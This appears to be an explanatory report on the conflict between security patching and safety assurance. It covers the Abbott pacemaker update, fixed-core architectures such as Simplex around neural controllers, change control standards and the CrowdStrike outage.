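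18% × 2<sup>−*t*/17.5</sup> + *h* × *t*

| Daily chance of a breach | Best day to patch | Risk of a bad patch | Risk of a breach while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.2% | 32 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| 0.4% | 15 | 9.9% | 6.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.8% | 0 | 18% | 0% | 18% |

On the day of release, waiting one more day lowers the risk of a bad patch by about 0.7 percentage points. If the daily chance of a breach is higher than that, it is best to patch immediately. If it is lower, each doubling of that chance makes the best date to patch 17.5 days earlier, but no earlier than the day of release.

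The best day to install a patch depends on the relative harm of a breach and a bad patch, as well as on the rate of attack. If a breach does ten times as much harm as a bad patch, the owner in the first row should install the patch at once. If a bad patch does four times as much harm as a breach, because it might stop a machine that keeps a patient alive, the best day moves from 50 to 85. Two engineers who agree about every probability can therefore recommend dates months apart if they judge the harms differently.

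The example also shows that the 2002 rule can pick the wrong day. Beattie and colleagues recommended patching on the day when the two risks are equal, and wrote that this gives the lowest total risk. In the last row, the risks are equal on about day 13 and add up to 21%, but patching on day 0 carries a total risk of only 18%. The total is lowest when waiting another day would add as much risk of a breach as it removes from the risk of a bad patch.

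Attacks can also start sooner, as Mandiant's figures suggest. Suppose nobody can exploit a flaw until some days after the patch appears, and the daily chance of a breach is 1% from then on. The owner should wait until just before the attacks start. If that takes 63 days, the 2018 average, the risk of a bad patch has fallen to 1.5% by then. If attackers are ready on the day of release, the owner should install the patch immediately and accept the full 18% risk that it is bad. Real owners don't know in advance when attacks will start, but waiting to learn whether a patch is bad is now much riskier than it used to be.

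These numbers shouldn't be used to schedule real patches. The patches behind them are about 25 years old, and a maker may revise a patch for a fault that would never have affected a particular owner. The model also treats each owner's loss separately, although a bad security update can disable machines around the world at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

Administrators do wait for one another in practice. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) followed online discussions of Microsoft's August 2017 updates, in which members shared news that a faulty patch had been fixed and re-released on August 30. They had a working patch about four weeks after the original release, a week before the next monthly batch. Beattie and colleagues noted in a footnote that if everyone followed their advice to delay, delaying would become much less effective, because fewer people would be trying the patch. An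 organisation that can test patches on its own equipment depends less on other people's experience. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations measure how long patches take to reach every machine and ask which checks along the way are critical and which are only bureaucratic inertia.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2017 doctors had to make this choice for patients with pacemakers. Researchers had found flaws in devices made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, that could let someone with commercially available equipment drain the battery or change the pacing. The FDA notice reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) gave the number of affected devices in the United States as 465,000, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the worldwide total at about 750,000. Abbott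 produced an update to the firmware, the software built into the device, that required authorisation from any equipment trying to communicate with the pacemaker.

A doctor had to install the update in person. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA published the malfunction rates from the company's earlier firmware updates, which give a forecast for the new one:

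| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected number if all 465,000 US devices were updated |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, previous version reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Nobody had a comparable figure for the chance that someone would build and use an attack while the pacemakers remained in service. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that an attacker would need a high level of skill and would have to be within radio range of the patient. Someone had demonstrated an attack publicly, but no ready-made code was available. The FDA knew of no harm to any patient.

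If a complete loss of function is as bad as a successful attack, the forecast implies that updating every US device is worthwhile when it prevents more than 14 successful attacks. The true threshold is probably lower, because a pacemaker that fails during the update does so in a clinic, where a doctor can respond. For patients who depended on constant pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. But in 2017 nobody could say even roughly how many attacks to expect.

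The FDA left the decision to doctors and patients, and told them to discuss it at the next regular visit. This spread the updates over many months, so later patients could benefit from the experience of earlier ones. Abbott's *Firmware Updates to Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators (ICDs) and Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy Defibrillators (CRT-Ds)* (2018) reports more than 50,000 pacemaker updates by April 2018, with no device failures and no serious adverse events. At the forecast rate, 50,000 updates would cause one or two complete failures on average, but there would be about a 22% chance of none, so this record doesn't show that the forecast was too pessimistic. Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018) reports that about 0.62% of devices stayed in backup mode after an incomplete update. That is nearly four times the forecast rate for incomplete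 updates, though the company's technical staff resolved every case.

Only a quarter of the 10,854 people with affected pacemakers in one study had the update, and only 3.9% of the 155 in a Canadian study did, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?*. Younger patients and those with newer implants were more likely to accept it, which makes sense because they would live with the vulnerability for longer.

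Leaving old firmware in place probably harmed at least one patient with another Abbott device, even though nobody attacked it. Elsevier's *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) describes a woman with an implanted defibrillator, whose case Xiaoxiao Qian and colleagues reported. Abbott had remotely updated nearly all the home monitors in use, but doctors had updated the firmware in only 24% of eligible devices. Her defibrillator, which still had the old firmware, connected to and disconnected from the monitor several times in a short period. It registered this as a possible cyberattack and switched to a backup mode that delivers a shock for any heart rate above 146 beats per minute. Her heart condition sometimes raised her rate above 150, and she received two shocks. Such false alarms were most frequent when an updated monitor was paired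 with old firmware, as was then the case for almost 75% of the affected Abbott defibrillators. Her doctors restored the original settings and installed the update.

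## Designs that keep the safety code fixed and patch the rest

Abbott could close the security flaw in its pacemakers only by replacing firmware that also paced the heart. If the code that needed patching had been separate from the pacing code, doctors would have had much less to weigh up. Braband and Schäbe (2021), in *Safety vs. Security*, argue that such separation resolves the conflict between safety evidence and security updates. Braband works for Siemens's rail business and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They call certified safety software "golden code" because everybody is reluctant to change it. They think the decisive factor is architecture, meaning how engineers divide a system into parts, whereas other engineers have looked to better management or to coordination between safety and security teams. They support their argument with example designs, not with tests of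 a working system.

### Two channels and a voter

One example is a railway switch, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. Moving it at the wrong moment could derail a train, so two computers, called channels, must both approve the movement.

The first channel is sealed and contains only the safety application. It has physical and logical protection against tampering, and it changes only when the safety application has to change. The second channel runs an identical copy of the safety application, alongside a virus checker and any other software that needs regular updates. After some integration tests, staff can patch this other software as often as they like without changing the safety application.

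When a request to move the switch arrives, each channel checks whether the movement is safe. A third component, the voter, moves the switch only if both answers are yes. The voter can also check that the two copies of the application still match by sending both channels a test command and comparing their responses.

If a bad patch makes the second channel approve an unsafe movement, the sealed channel still rejects it and the switch stays where it is. If the patch makes the second channel reject a safe movement, the switch also stays where it is, and trains wait until someone fixes the patch. A patch that made the second channel approve everything would be harder to notice, because the switch would seem to work normally. The decision would then depend on the sealed channel alone, and a hardware fault there could move the switch at the wrong time.

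An attacker who takes over the patchable channel can do no more than a bad patch could. They can block movements but can't cause one without the sealed channel's approval. However, this depends on the inputs, power supply and communications, which Braband and Schäbe omit from their diagram, and they say that there is still some homework to do. If the sealed channel receives its track data through the patchable one, the attacker can report an occupied track as empty, and both channels will approve the movement.

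The design gives no protection against a flaw in the safety application. Both copies make the same mistake, their answers match, and the voter moves the switch. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, reports that in nuclear plants, software faults common to every identical copy are engineers' main worry about several channels failing together. The established defence is to use different designs. A second team could write a different safety application for one of the channels, but then the company would need two sets of safety evidence, and harmless differences between the programs would sometimes block the switch. If an attacker can trigger the flaw, someone has to change the golden code in a hurry, which the design was meant to avoid.

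Requiring two approvals makes wrong movements rarer and needless stops more common. Suppose random hardware faults make each channel independently approve 1 in 1,000 unsafe requests and reject 1 in 1,000 safe ones. The pair would approve 1 in a million unsafe requests but reject about 2 in 1,000 safe ones.

The switch also can't move while the second channel restarts after a patch. Braband and Schäbe suggest using more channels, such as two sealed and two patchable ones, and requiring a majority to agree. A majority of four is three, so staff could patch one channel at a time without stopping the railway. An attacker who controlled both patchable channels would still need a sealed one to move the switch, but could stop the trains, because two sealed channels are not a majority.

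Railways can usually accept this because a stopped train is fairly safe. Nuclear reactors are different, as Mugarza, Parra and Jacob (2018) explain in *Analysis of Existing Dynamic Software Updating Techniques*. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 6.5% of its previous power as heat from radioactive decay, so its cooling system has to keep running. At Fukushima, the reactors shut down after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled the emergency power for the cooling systems and three reactors melted down. A voter that turned off the cooling whenever two computers disagreed would be dangerous, as would one that stopped an infusion pump that was delivering a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure.

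### Security around an unchanged core

Braband and Schäbe also describe an "onion skin" model, in which layers of security software surround an unchanged safety core. Messages from outside reach the core only through these layers, which staff can patch freely.

This approach needs less duplicate hardware than the two-channel design, but it has no sealed second channel to fall back on if an attacker gets through the outer layers. The layers can, however, help with a flaw in the safety application. If someone discovers a message that makes the core fail, staff can add a rule the same day to block it and repair the core later, provided that the outer layer can recognise every version of the message.

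The safety system may also have to monitor the security layers. Until an attack arrives, a firewall that has stopped filtering looks much like one that works. Encryption between two stations is easier to check, because if one end fails, readable messages stop arriving at the other.

The model works in its pure form only if engineers can strictly separate the safety functions from the security functions, but railway signalling often needs some encryption inside the core. Braband and Schäbe recommend choosing an algorithm for the core that is stronger than currently necessary, and adding a stronger one to the outer layer when attackers get closer to breaking it. They would keep firewalls and interface drivers out of the core because these need constant patching.

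### The Simplex architecture

Neither design helps much when the software that needs frequent updates also steers the vehicle. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes a way to use a complex controller without trusting it. Crenshaw (2008) sums up the resulting Simplex architecture as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers first used it to test new controllers and to update running control systems.

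*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The computer then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. A programmer could replace the fast program every day and the results would still be correct.

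Checking a command to a vehicle is harder because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the plane should stay within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

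*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses a car approaching a wall to explain where to draw the boundary. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The backup controller therefore has to take over while braking can still prevent a crash.

Suppose the backup can only brake, with deceleration *b*, and the computer checks the car every *T* seconds. Between checks, the worst thing the main controller can do is accelerate as hard as possible, at *a*. At speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall, the main controller may keep control only if

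*d* > *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² ÷ 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then.

For example, a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². The rule requires 11.4 metres, so if the car is 12 metres from the wall, the main controller keeps control. If the car then accelerates as hard as it can, at the next check it is 10.99 metres away and moving at 10.2 metres per second. The rule now requires 11.8 metres, so the backup brakes, and the car stops about 0.6 metres from the wall.

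The rule depends on the engine and brakes, not on the main controller's code. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, although they still want some confidence in that controller. But the rule needs accurate figures for the car. If a wet road halved the braking, the car would need 20.8 metres to stop and would hit the wall.

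The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. It can do this without stopping the system, for example by making an aircraft circle or putting a spacecraft into a safe orbit. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that could not have finished the training flight levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

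### Simplex around neural networks

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on two machines controlled by small neural networks. In both, a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated sections, kept the network in one section and the safety software in another.

The first machine balanced a pole on a rotating arm. A formula combined the positions and speeds of the pole and arm into an instability index. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller was sure to recover. The simple controller took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1, so that control didn't switch back and forth. When someone pushed the pole hard, the simple controller recovered it. Strictly, the monitor should have predicted the next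 state, as in the car example, but the computer didn't have time. The researchers relied on a cautious estimate of the boundary instead, and saw no failures in their experiments.

The second machine was a rover driving down a corridor. A laser sensor measured the distance to obstacles, and the safety software limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1 in a middle zone, and stopped the rover close up. After a stop, a person had to let the network resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety software ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed to 2 metres per second. The speed limits took effect near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

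Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that a similar design stayed safe under adversarial attacks on the neural controller itself.

The rover's side zones show how easily the safety argument can come to depend on the network. Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones at the rover's full speed of about 3 metres per second. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered the smaller zones safe partly because the network's normal output could never exceed 1 metre per second. If a developer installed a network that could drive the rover faster, someone would have to check the side zones again, even though the safety software hadn't changed.

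### Cetratus and UP2DATE

Engineers also need a way to install a new version on a system that has to keep running. *Quarantine-mode based Live Patching for Zero Downtime Safety-critical Systems* (Mugarza Inchausti, 2019) describes a prototype framework for this called Cetratus. It runs the current and new versions of each updatable component in separate, isolated compartments. Both versions receive the same inputs, but the system ignores the new version's outputs. An auditor compares the two versions and either approves the switch or rejects the patch.

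In the first demonstration, Cetratus updated a prototype energy management system for a residential building so that it encrypted residents' data before sending it to a cloud service. The system kept to its 25-millisecond cycle even with both versions running. But Mugarza Inchausti had classed the two components with safety requirements, the controllers for the car charger and the battery, as not upgradable. The test therefore supports patching other code while the safety code stays fixed, but it provides little evidence about patching the safety code itself.

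The second demonstration, on a laboratory bench, changed how a train authenticates radio messages. While the new version was in quarantine, a message arrived that lowered the train's permitted speed to 120 km/h. The old version could not authenticate the message and discarded it. The new version could read it, but the system was ignoring that version's outputs, so the permitted speed stayed at 250 km/h until another message arrived after the switch. The simulated train was travelling at only about 103 km/h, but a faster one could have missed an order to slow down. Mugarza Inchausti suggests sending each message twice during an update, once for each version.

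Cetratus needs twice the memory and processing time for every updatable component. The thesis does not specify how the auditor should decide whether a new version is good enough. It warns that recertifying a system after even a minimal change could cost at least as much as the original assessment.

UP2DATE, a European research project, designed a system for remote updates. *Safety and Security Concept for Software Updates on Mixed-criticality Systems*, by Mugarza, Yarza and colleagues, describes its use in a car. Each update must first pass tests for compatibility with the car's existing software and hardware. A server then sends it to a powerful gateway computer in the car, which installs it or passes it on to older control units that are too weak to run their own security functions. Software on the gateway then watches for faults and must react before they become dangerous. A remote server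 checks for performance changes that might indicate malicious code.

The paper contains a design and a risk assessment, and leaves validation in cars and trains for later. The assessment rates administrator mistakes and configuration errors among the more likely problems, and separating the software does little to prevent either. It also assumes that the car can always reach a safe state, which is harder in the fast lane of a motorway than in a car park.

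### Which AI systems a fixed check can protect

These designs all rely on safety software that can stay the same while other software changes. For an AI system, engineers would have to define in advance what counts as unsafe, in terms a simple program can measure. They would also need a fallback that is safe whenever the program might switch to it.

| Use of AI | What a simple program can check | Fallback | What the check misses |
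|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a robot | Speed and distance to obstacles | Brake | Obstacles the sensor can't detect |
| Suggesting infusion rates | Whether the rate is within set limits | Keep the current rate and call a nurse | A wrong rate within the limits |
| Paying bills | The amount, and whether the payee is on an approved list | Hold the payment | An inflated bill from an approved payee |
| Giving advice in open conversation | Little beyond particular words and phrases | None that is always safe | Most harmful advice |

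A speed limit on a robot suits this design because the developer can retrain the network every week without changing the limit, as long as the brakes, the floor and the sensor stay the same. Nesti and colleagues had to set their rover's limits by experiment because it slid on the smooth corridor floor, so a different floor could require different limits.

An infusion pump's fixed limits would catch some of a model's errors but not others. Sha discusses pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers at the press of a button, and points out that nobody can verify a patient. The pump therefore has to be safe whatever the patient does, and its limit on the rate would work the same way if a model pressed the button. But that limit doesn't ensure that a permitted dose is right for a particular patient. If the model began to suggest adult doses for small children, the check would catch this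 only if it also received each patient's weight. A maximum rate would also never catch a dose that is too low, which could be just as harmful.

A fixed check can suit some of a robot's risks but not others. In *ARC-2*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) would trigger a safe shutdown procedure whenever a robot detects a collision, uses too much force or suddenly leaves its approved area. But in their hypothetical example of a robot that moves patients out of wheelchairs, human raters score how well it preserves the patients' dignity. The raters' agreement is 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and Eide and Holt require at least 0.80. They would therefore have a person supervise this part of every transfer instead of certifying the robot for it.

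Advice in open conversation is the hardest case. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol they can take. The usual answer may be right for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with liver disease who hasn't mentioned it. No instrument measures how close the conversation is to causing harm, and the harm may come days later. Refusing to answer isn't a safe fallback, because the person may already have taken an overdose and need urgent help. Developers can put a filter around the model, but a filter that could judge such answers would need much of the model's medical knowledge and its own updates.

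## How security practice controls changes

Even if engineers can keep the safety code unchanged, they still have to patch the software around it, and a bad patch can stop trains or disrupt a hospital. Security staff manage this risk with change control. Its aim is adequate security and low risk without preventing the organisation from doing its work, according to NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019).

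### One patch at a hospital

Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps get their drug library from a management server, with a second server as a backup. The maker of the servers' operating system announces a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on them, and releases a patch.

The hospital first has to know that it owns the flawed software. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), another NIST guide, recommends an inventory that covers every program, down to the packages and libraries inside it, and records who manages each machine and when staff may restart it. Souppaya and Scarfone no longer consider a monthly or quarterly scan good enough, because machines and software change too often.

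The hospital then triages the flaw, deciding how urgent it is and what to do about it. It could accept the risk, reduce it with a patch or a firewall, share it through insurance, or avoid it by removing the software. Souppaya and Scarfone think it is not feasible to assess every new vulnerability from scratch. They advise sorting equipment in advance into groups with similar needs and writing a plan for each group. The pump servers and the office laptops would be in different groups, and when a flaw appeared, staff would only have to choose between existing plans.

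The hospital uses the impact analysis to find anything else the patch could affect. It checks whether the pump's maker supports the patched operating system, whether a restart will interrupt drug library updates, and whether the patch could change the network settings through which the pumps reach the server. The network settings matter because one of the Ivenix faults stopped a pump that repeatedly failed to get a network address. NIST's *September 2011 ITL Bulletin* (2011) lists a template for security impact analysis among the guide's appendices, along with a sample change request. The rule in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, requires reviewers to consider security and privacy but doesn't mention safety, so the hospital has to add safety to the analysis itself.

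Someone with the authority to do so then approves or rejects the change, and the hospital records the decision.

Before testing the patch, staff check its digital signature. The maker computes the signature from the patch with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the patch and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the patch works. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend a second check just before installation, in case someone has tampered with the file since the hospital downloaded it.

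Staff next install the patch on a test server with a few pumps attached. They check that it closes the flaw and that the pumps still receive the right drug library. If it passes, they begin a staged rollout. Ginter's *How Likely Is That To Kill Anyone?* describes industrial engineers patching the least vital equipment first, then the backup machines, and then switching over to the patched backups. If anything goes wrong, they switch back to the unpatched originals. An organisation with thousands of computers might instead try the patch on its technical staff's computers for a few days, then on those of volunteers across the organisation for a few weeks. Engineers call these first machines *canaries*.

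Canaries can miss rare faults. If a patch crashes 1 machine in 1,000, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one of 100 canaries will crash. The organisation would need about 3,000 canaries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. More canaries don't help with a slow fault, such as one that appears only after a battery has aged for months.

After the rollout, staff monitor the servers for unusual behaviour, which could be a sign of a fault or of an attacker having compromised the patch before its release. They also check that the patch is still installed, because a colleague might restore an old backup that contains the flaw.

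If the patch causes trouble, staff roll back to the previous version. That reopens the flaw, so they need some other protection, such as a firewall rule, until a better patch arrives. Finally, they record the installed version as the new baseline. The record also helps investigators if someone later breaks in.

For industrial systems, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), usually known by its number, IEC 62443-2-3, divides this work between the equipment's supplier and its owner. *Security Issues and Software Updates Management in the Industrial Internet of Things* sets out the states through which a patch passes:

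| Step | Who carries it out | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Test with the supplier's product | Supplier | Approved, not approved or not applicable |
| Test at the owner's site | Owner | Authorised or not authorised |
| Make available for installation | Owner | Effective |
| Install | Owner | Installed |

The owner tests the patch again because the supplier can't reproduce every site's combination of equipment. The owner may authorise a patch without testing it if an inspection shows that no test is necessary. IEC 62443-2-3 includes a standard file format that suppliers can use to tell owners which patches are compatible with their products. Its 2015 text remains in use, and Standards Australia (2025) adopted it unchanged.

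### Who may approve a change

A hospital can't hold a meeting about every patch, so it needs different procedures for different changes. Organisations commonly use three:

| Type | Example | Who approves it | Impact analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Monthly patches for office laptops | A change board approves the plan once, and staff then install each patch | When the board approves the plan |
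| Normal | A new version of the pump server's software | The change board, case by case | Before approval |
| Emergency | A patch for a server that attackers are breaking into | A manager whom the board has named in advance | Brief at first, completed afterwards |

A change board is a group of managers and specialists who review proposed changes. The discussion in NIST's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* lists such boards as one way to control changes. In an example from assessment guidance that Truyo reproduces, managers and technical leads meet monthly to review every proposal. That schedule may suit a new version of the server software, but it is too slow for a three-day deadline like CISA's.

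*NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7*, in which the compliance company The Art of Service paraphrases the guide by Johnson and colleagues, describes a procedure for emergency changes. Staff make the change without the board's usual review, but within a set time they must document it, analyse its effect on security and ask the board to ratify it.

In an emergency, Souppaya and Scarfone would keep most of the ordinary steps but speed them up. They still suggest trying the patch on a few canaries, for a few minutes to a few hours, to confirm that it isn't corrupted and doesn't break the software.

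Neglecting routine patches makes emergencies harder to handle. A new patch often depends on earlier ones, so an organisation that has skipped six months of updates may have to install them all in one night, with little time to test them. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore advise giving people some choice about when to install a routine patch, but forcing installation after a grace period.

### When a security update has to wait for a safety analysis

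IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), also called IEC TR 63069, explains how to use the safety standard IEC 61508 with the security standard IEC 62443. One of its rules, as reported in *Security Issues and Software Updates Management in the Industrial Internet of Things*, is that nobody should apply a security update to a safety system before analysing the update's impact on safety. Security experts should also review changes to a safety system, because these could undermine the assessment of security risks. These rules are guidance, not requirements, because IEC TR 63069 is a technical report.

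In an emergency, the usual security procedure lets staff patch first and finish the analysis later, but the safety rule in IEC TR 63069 puts the analysis first. In an industrial plant, that analysis can take a long time. Ginter describes a refinery that shuts down for maintenance once every three years. Engineers spend up to six years planning the changes for each shutdown, then take about two weeks to bring the plant back to full capacity while they look for problems. The following Tuesday, Microsoft releases a Windows update with 17 fixes. The engineers don't have the source code, and even if they did, they probably couldn't find people to analyse it with enough confidence. Some sites test such an update for months, and others wait for the next shutdown. Equipment that a vendor has certified for safety, at a cost of up to half a million dollars, can't use the update until the vendor certifies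 it again.

Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells hardware for protecting industrial networks, so he has a commercial reason to stress how hard those networks are to patch. But Souppaya and Scarfone, who want organisations to patch faster, recognise the same obstacle. They note that manufacturers of equipment that affects human safety may require customers to wait for extensive testing and certification before installing an update. A customer who installs it sooner may lose the warranty and future support.

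The rule still allows some action in the meantime. IEC TR 63069 lists other responses to a security incident, including turning off some functions or shutting the system down in a controlled way. The owner can also add firewall rules around an old system. These measures allow time for the analysis, but they can also affect safety. Disconnecting a hospital's pumps cuts off their drug library updates, and shutting down a refinery means restarting it, which carries the risks that Ginter describes.

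An owner can reduce this problem by analysing likely emergency measures before they are needed. The hospital could work out how long its pumps can safely run without the server, what nurses should check during that time and who may order the disconnection. If an attack came, staff would already have a safety analysis for disconnecting the pumps and could begin one for the patch. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend similar advance reviews for equipment that nobody can patch, though their concern is whether the protection would be adequate, not how it would affect safety.

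Requiring a safety analysis before a patch is installed doesn't help if every available measure is dangerous. If attackers can already control a chemical plant's safety system, and the plant can't be isolated or safely shut down, its owner has to choose between an unanalysed patch and a continuing attack. Following the rule could then be more dangerous than installing the patch. The existing safety evidence offers little reassurance either, because it probably depends on the assumption that attackers can't control the system.

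Ginter advises controlling changes strictly on the systems that could do the most harm and patching aggressively on the systems most exposed to attack. Remote access software, for example, is often very exposed but rarely essential to safety. He regards a system that is both very dangerous and very exposed as a bad design that needs urgent correction.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company sent out a small update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, to gather information about possible new attack techniques. More than 8 million Windows systems began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass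 IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program and, between releases, by sending content files containing patterns for the sensor to look for. In February 2024 a new version of the program introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed the mismatch. In the tests, and in the first several content files of this type sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.

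The July 19 file contained a specific pattern in the 21st field. When the program tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A program called the Content Validator had checked the file before release but found nothing wrong, because it used the written definition of the pattern, which specified 21 values.

New versions of the sensor went through much stricter checks than content files. CrowdStrike ran stress tests and tests with deliberately malformed inputs, then put the new versions through Microsoft's certification programme. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files had no staged rollout, and customers could not hold them back in the same way. CrowdStrike designed these files to respond to new threats quickly without changing the code in the kernel, and it stresses that such content "is configuration data; it is not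 code or a kernel driver".

That description is correct, but data can determine which parts of a program run. The faulty instruction had been on customers' computers since they installed the new version, and the content file caused it to run with a missing value for the first time. Microsoft's certification tests could not rule this out because they used the content files that were current at the time, so they did not cover the combination customers were running once CrowdStrike sent a new file. In its discussion of change control, NIST counts configuration settings as changes, along with upgrades and modifications. If a company decides how carefully to release a change based on whether it is code, it can miss what the change could do.

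Even a short staged rollout would probably have revealed this fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a common kind of communication between programs. If CrowdStrike had begun with one in every 10,000 of the affected computers, about 800 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The delay would have done little harm, since the company described the update as part of regular operations.

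CrowdStrike made or promised changes at each point where it could have stopped the fault:

| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| The code supplied 20 values for 21 fields | The code supplies 21, and the build tools check that the numbers match |
| The program could read past the end of the list | The program checks the length of the list first |
| The tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field |
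| The validator relied on the written definition | New checks compare the file with the values the program actually receives |
| CrowdStrike did not test every new set of patterns in the program | Every new set goes through testing |
| Content files had no staged rollout | Files go to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each |

The first four changes mainly prevent the same fault or similar ones. The staged rollout can also limit the damage from faults nobody has anticipated, so it is probably the most important change. Customers can now choose where and when to install content files too, although waiting delays their protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its development and release process. It published its analysis less than three weeks after the outage, too early to show how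 well these measures worked.

Souppaya and Scarfone argue that disruption from patching is largely controllable, while disruption from a security incident is largely uncontrollable. That is a good argument for a hospital that tests its own patches and chooses when to install them. It didn't apply to CrowdStrike's customers, who had no chance to test or refuse this file. In IEC 62443-2-3's terms, the update went straight from the supplier's approval to installation, without the owner's authorisation.

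### Certificates that name one version

Some security rules have also given people a reason to leave flawed software unchanged. Governments often require certified security products. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating such products, and FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and check signatures. In both schemes, a laboratory examines a product and an authority issues a certificate that names the version examined.

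Suppose version 3.1 of a module is certified, but someone finds a serious flaw in it and the maker releases version 3.2. The new version is not yet certified, while the old one stays certified unless the authority withdraws its certificate. An agency that may use only certified modules would have to keep using a version it knows is flawed. Souppaya and Scarfone give this as one reason an organisation may be unable to patch immediately.

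The requirement is reasonable because a mistake in an encryption routine can make its output easy for an attacker to decode even though it still looks random, and a hospital's ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. The certificate provides evidence that few customers could produce themselves, but it applies to only one version.

Common Criteria handles changes through a procedure called assurance continuity. The maker writes an impact analysis that lists each change and the evaluation evidence it affects. If the certification authority agrees that the effect on assurance is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. If the effect is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where they still apply. As with safety software, a one-line change can be major if the product's security depends on that line.

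Extending a certificate in this way doesn't include a new search for vulnerabilities. A product could therefore keep its certificate through several minor changes while attackers' methods improved. The procedure also allows a laboratory to reassess an unchanged product against newer attacks.

NIST has a shorter procedure for revalidating cryptographic modules after a publicly listed vulnerability is repaired, but the patched module has no certificate until revalidation is complete. FedRAMP, the US cloud programme, addressed this gap in a 2025 policy that lets cloud providers use patched versions from the update stream of a validated module. FedRAMP prefers these to a validated version with a known vulnerability, accepting some uncertainty about the new code to avoid a flaw that attackers may already know how to exploit. The original validation still matters because the patched module must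 derive from one that passed.

### What change control depends on

Change control works well for ordinary software because four conditions usually hold, at least roughly. AI models may not meet them as well.

Engineers need to be able to identify the flaw. A typical vulnerability has an entry in a public catalogue, which lists the affected versions. The hospital can compare these with its inventory, set a deadline, and later check that the patch is installed. If a supplier could say only that its product sometimes behaved badly, the hospital wouldn't know which machines to patch or how to tell when the problem was gone.

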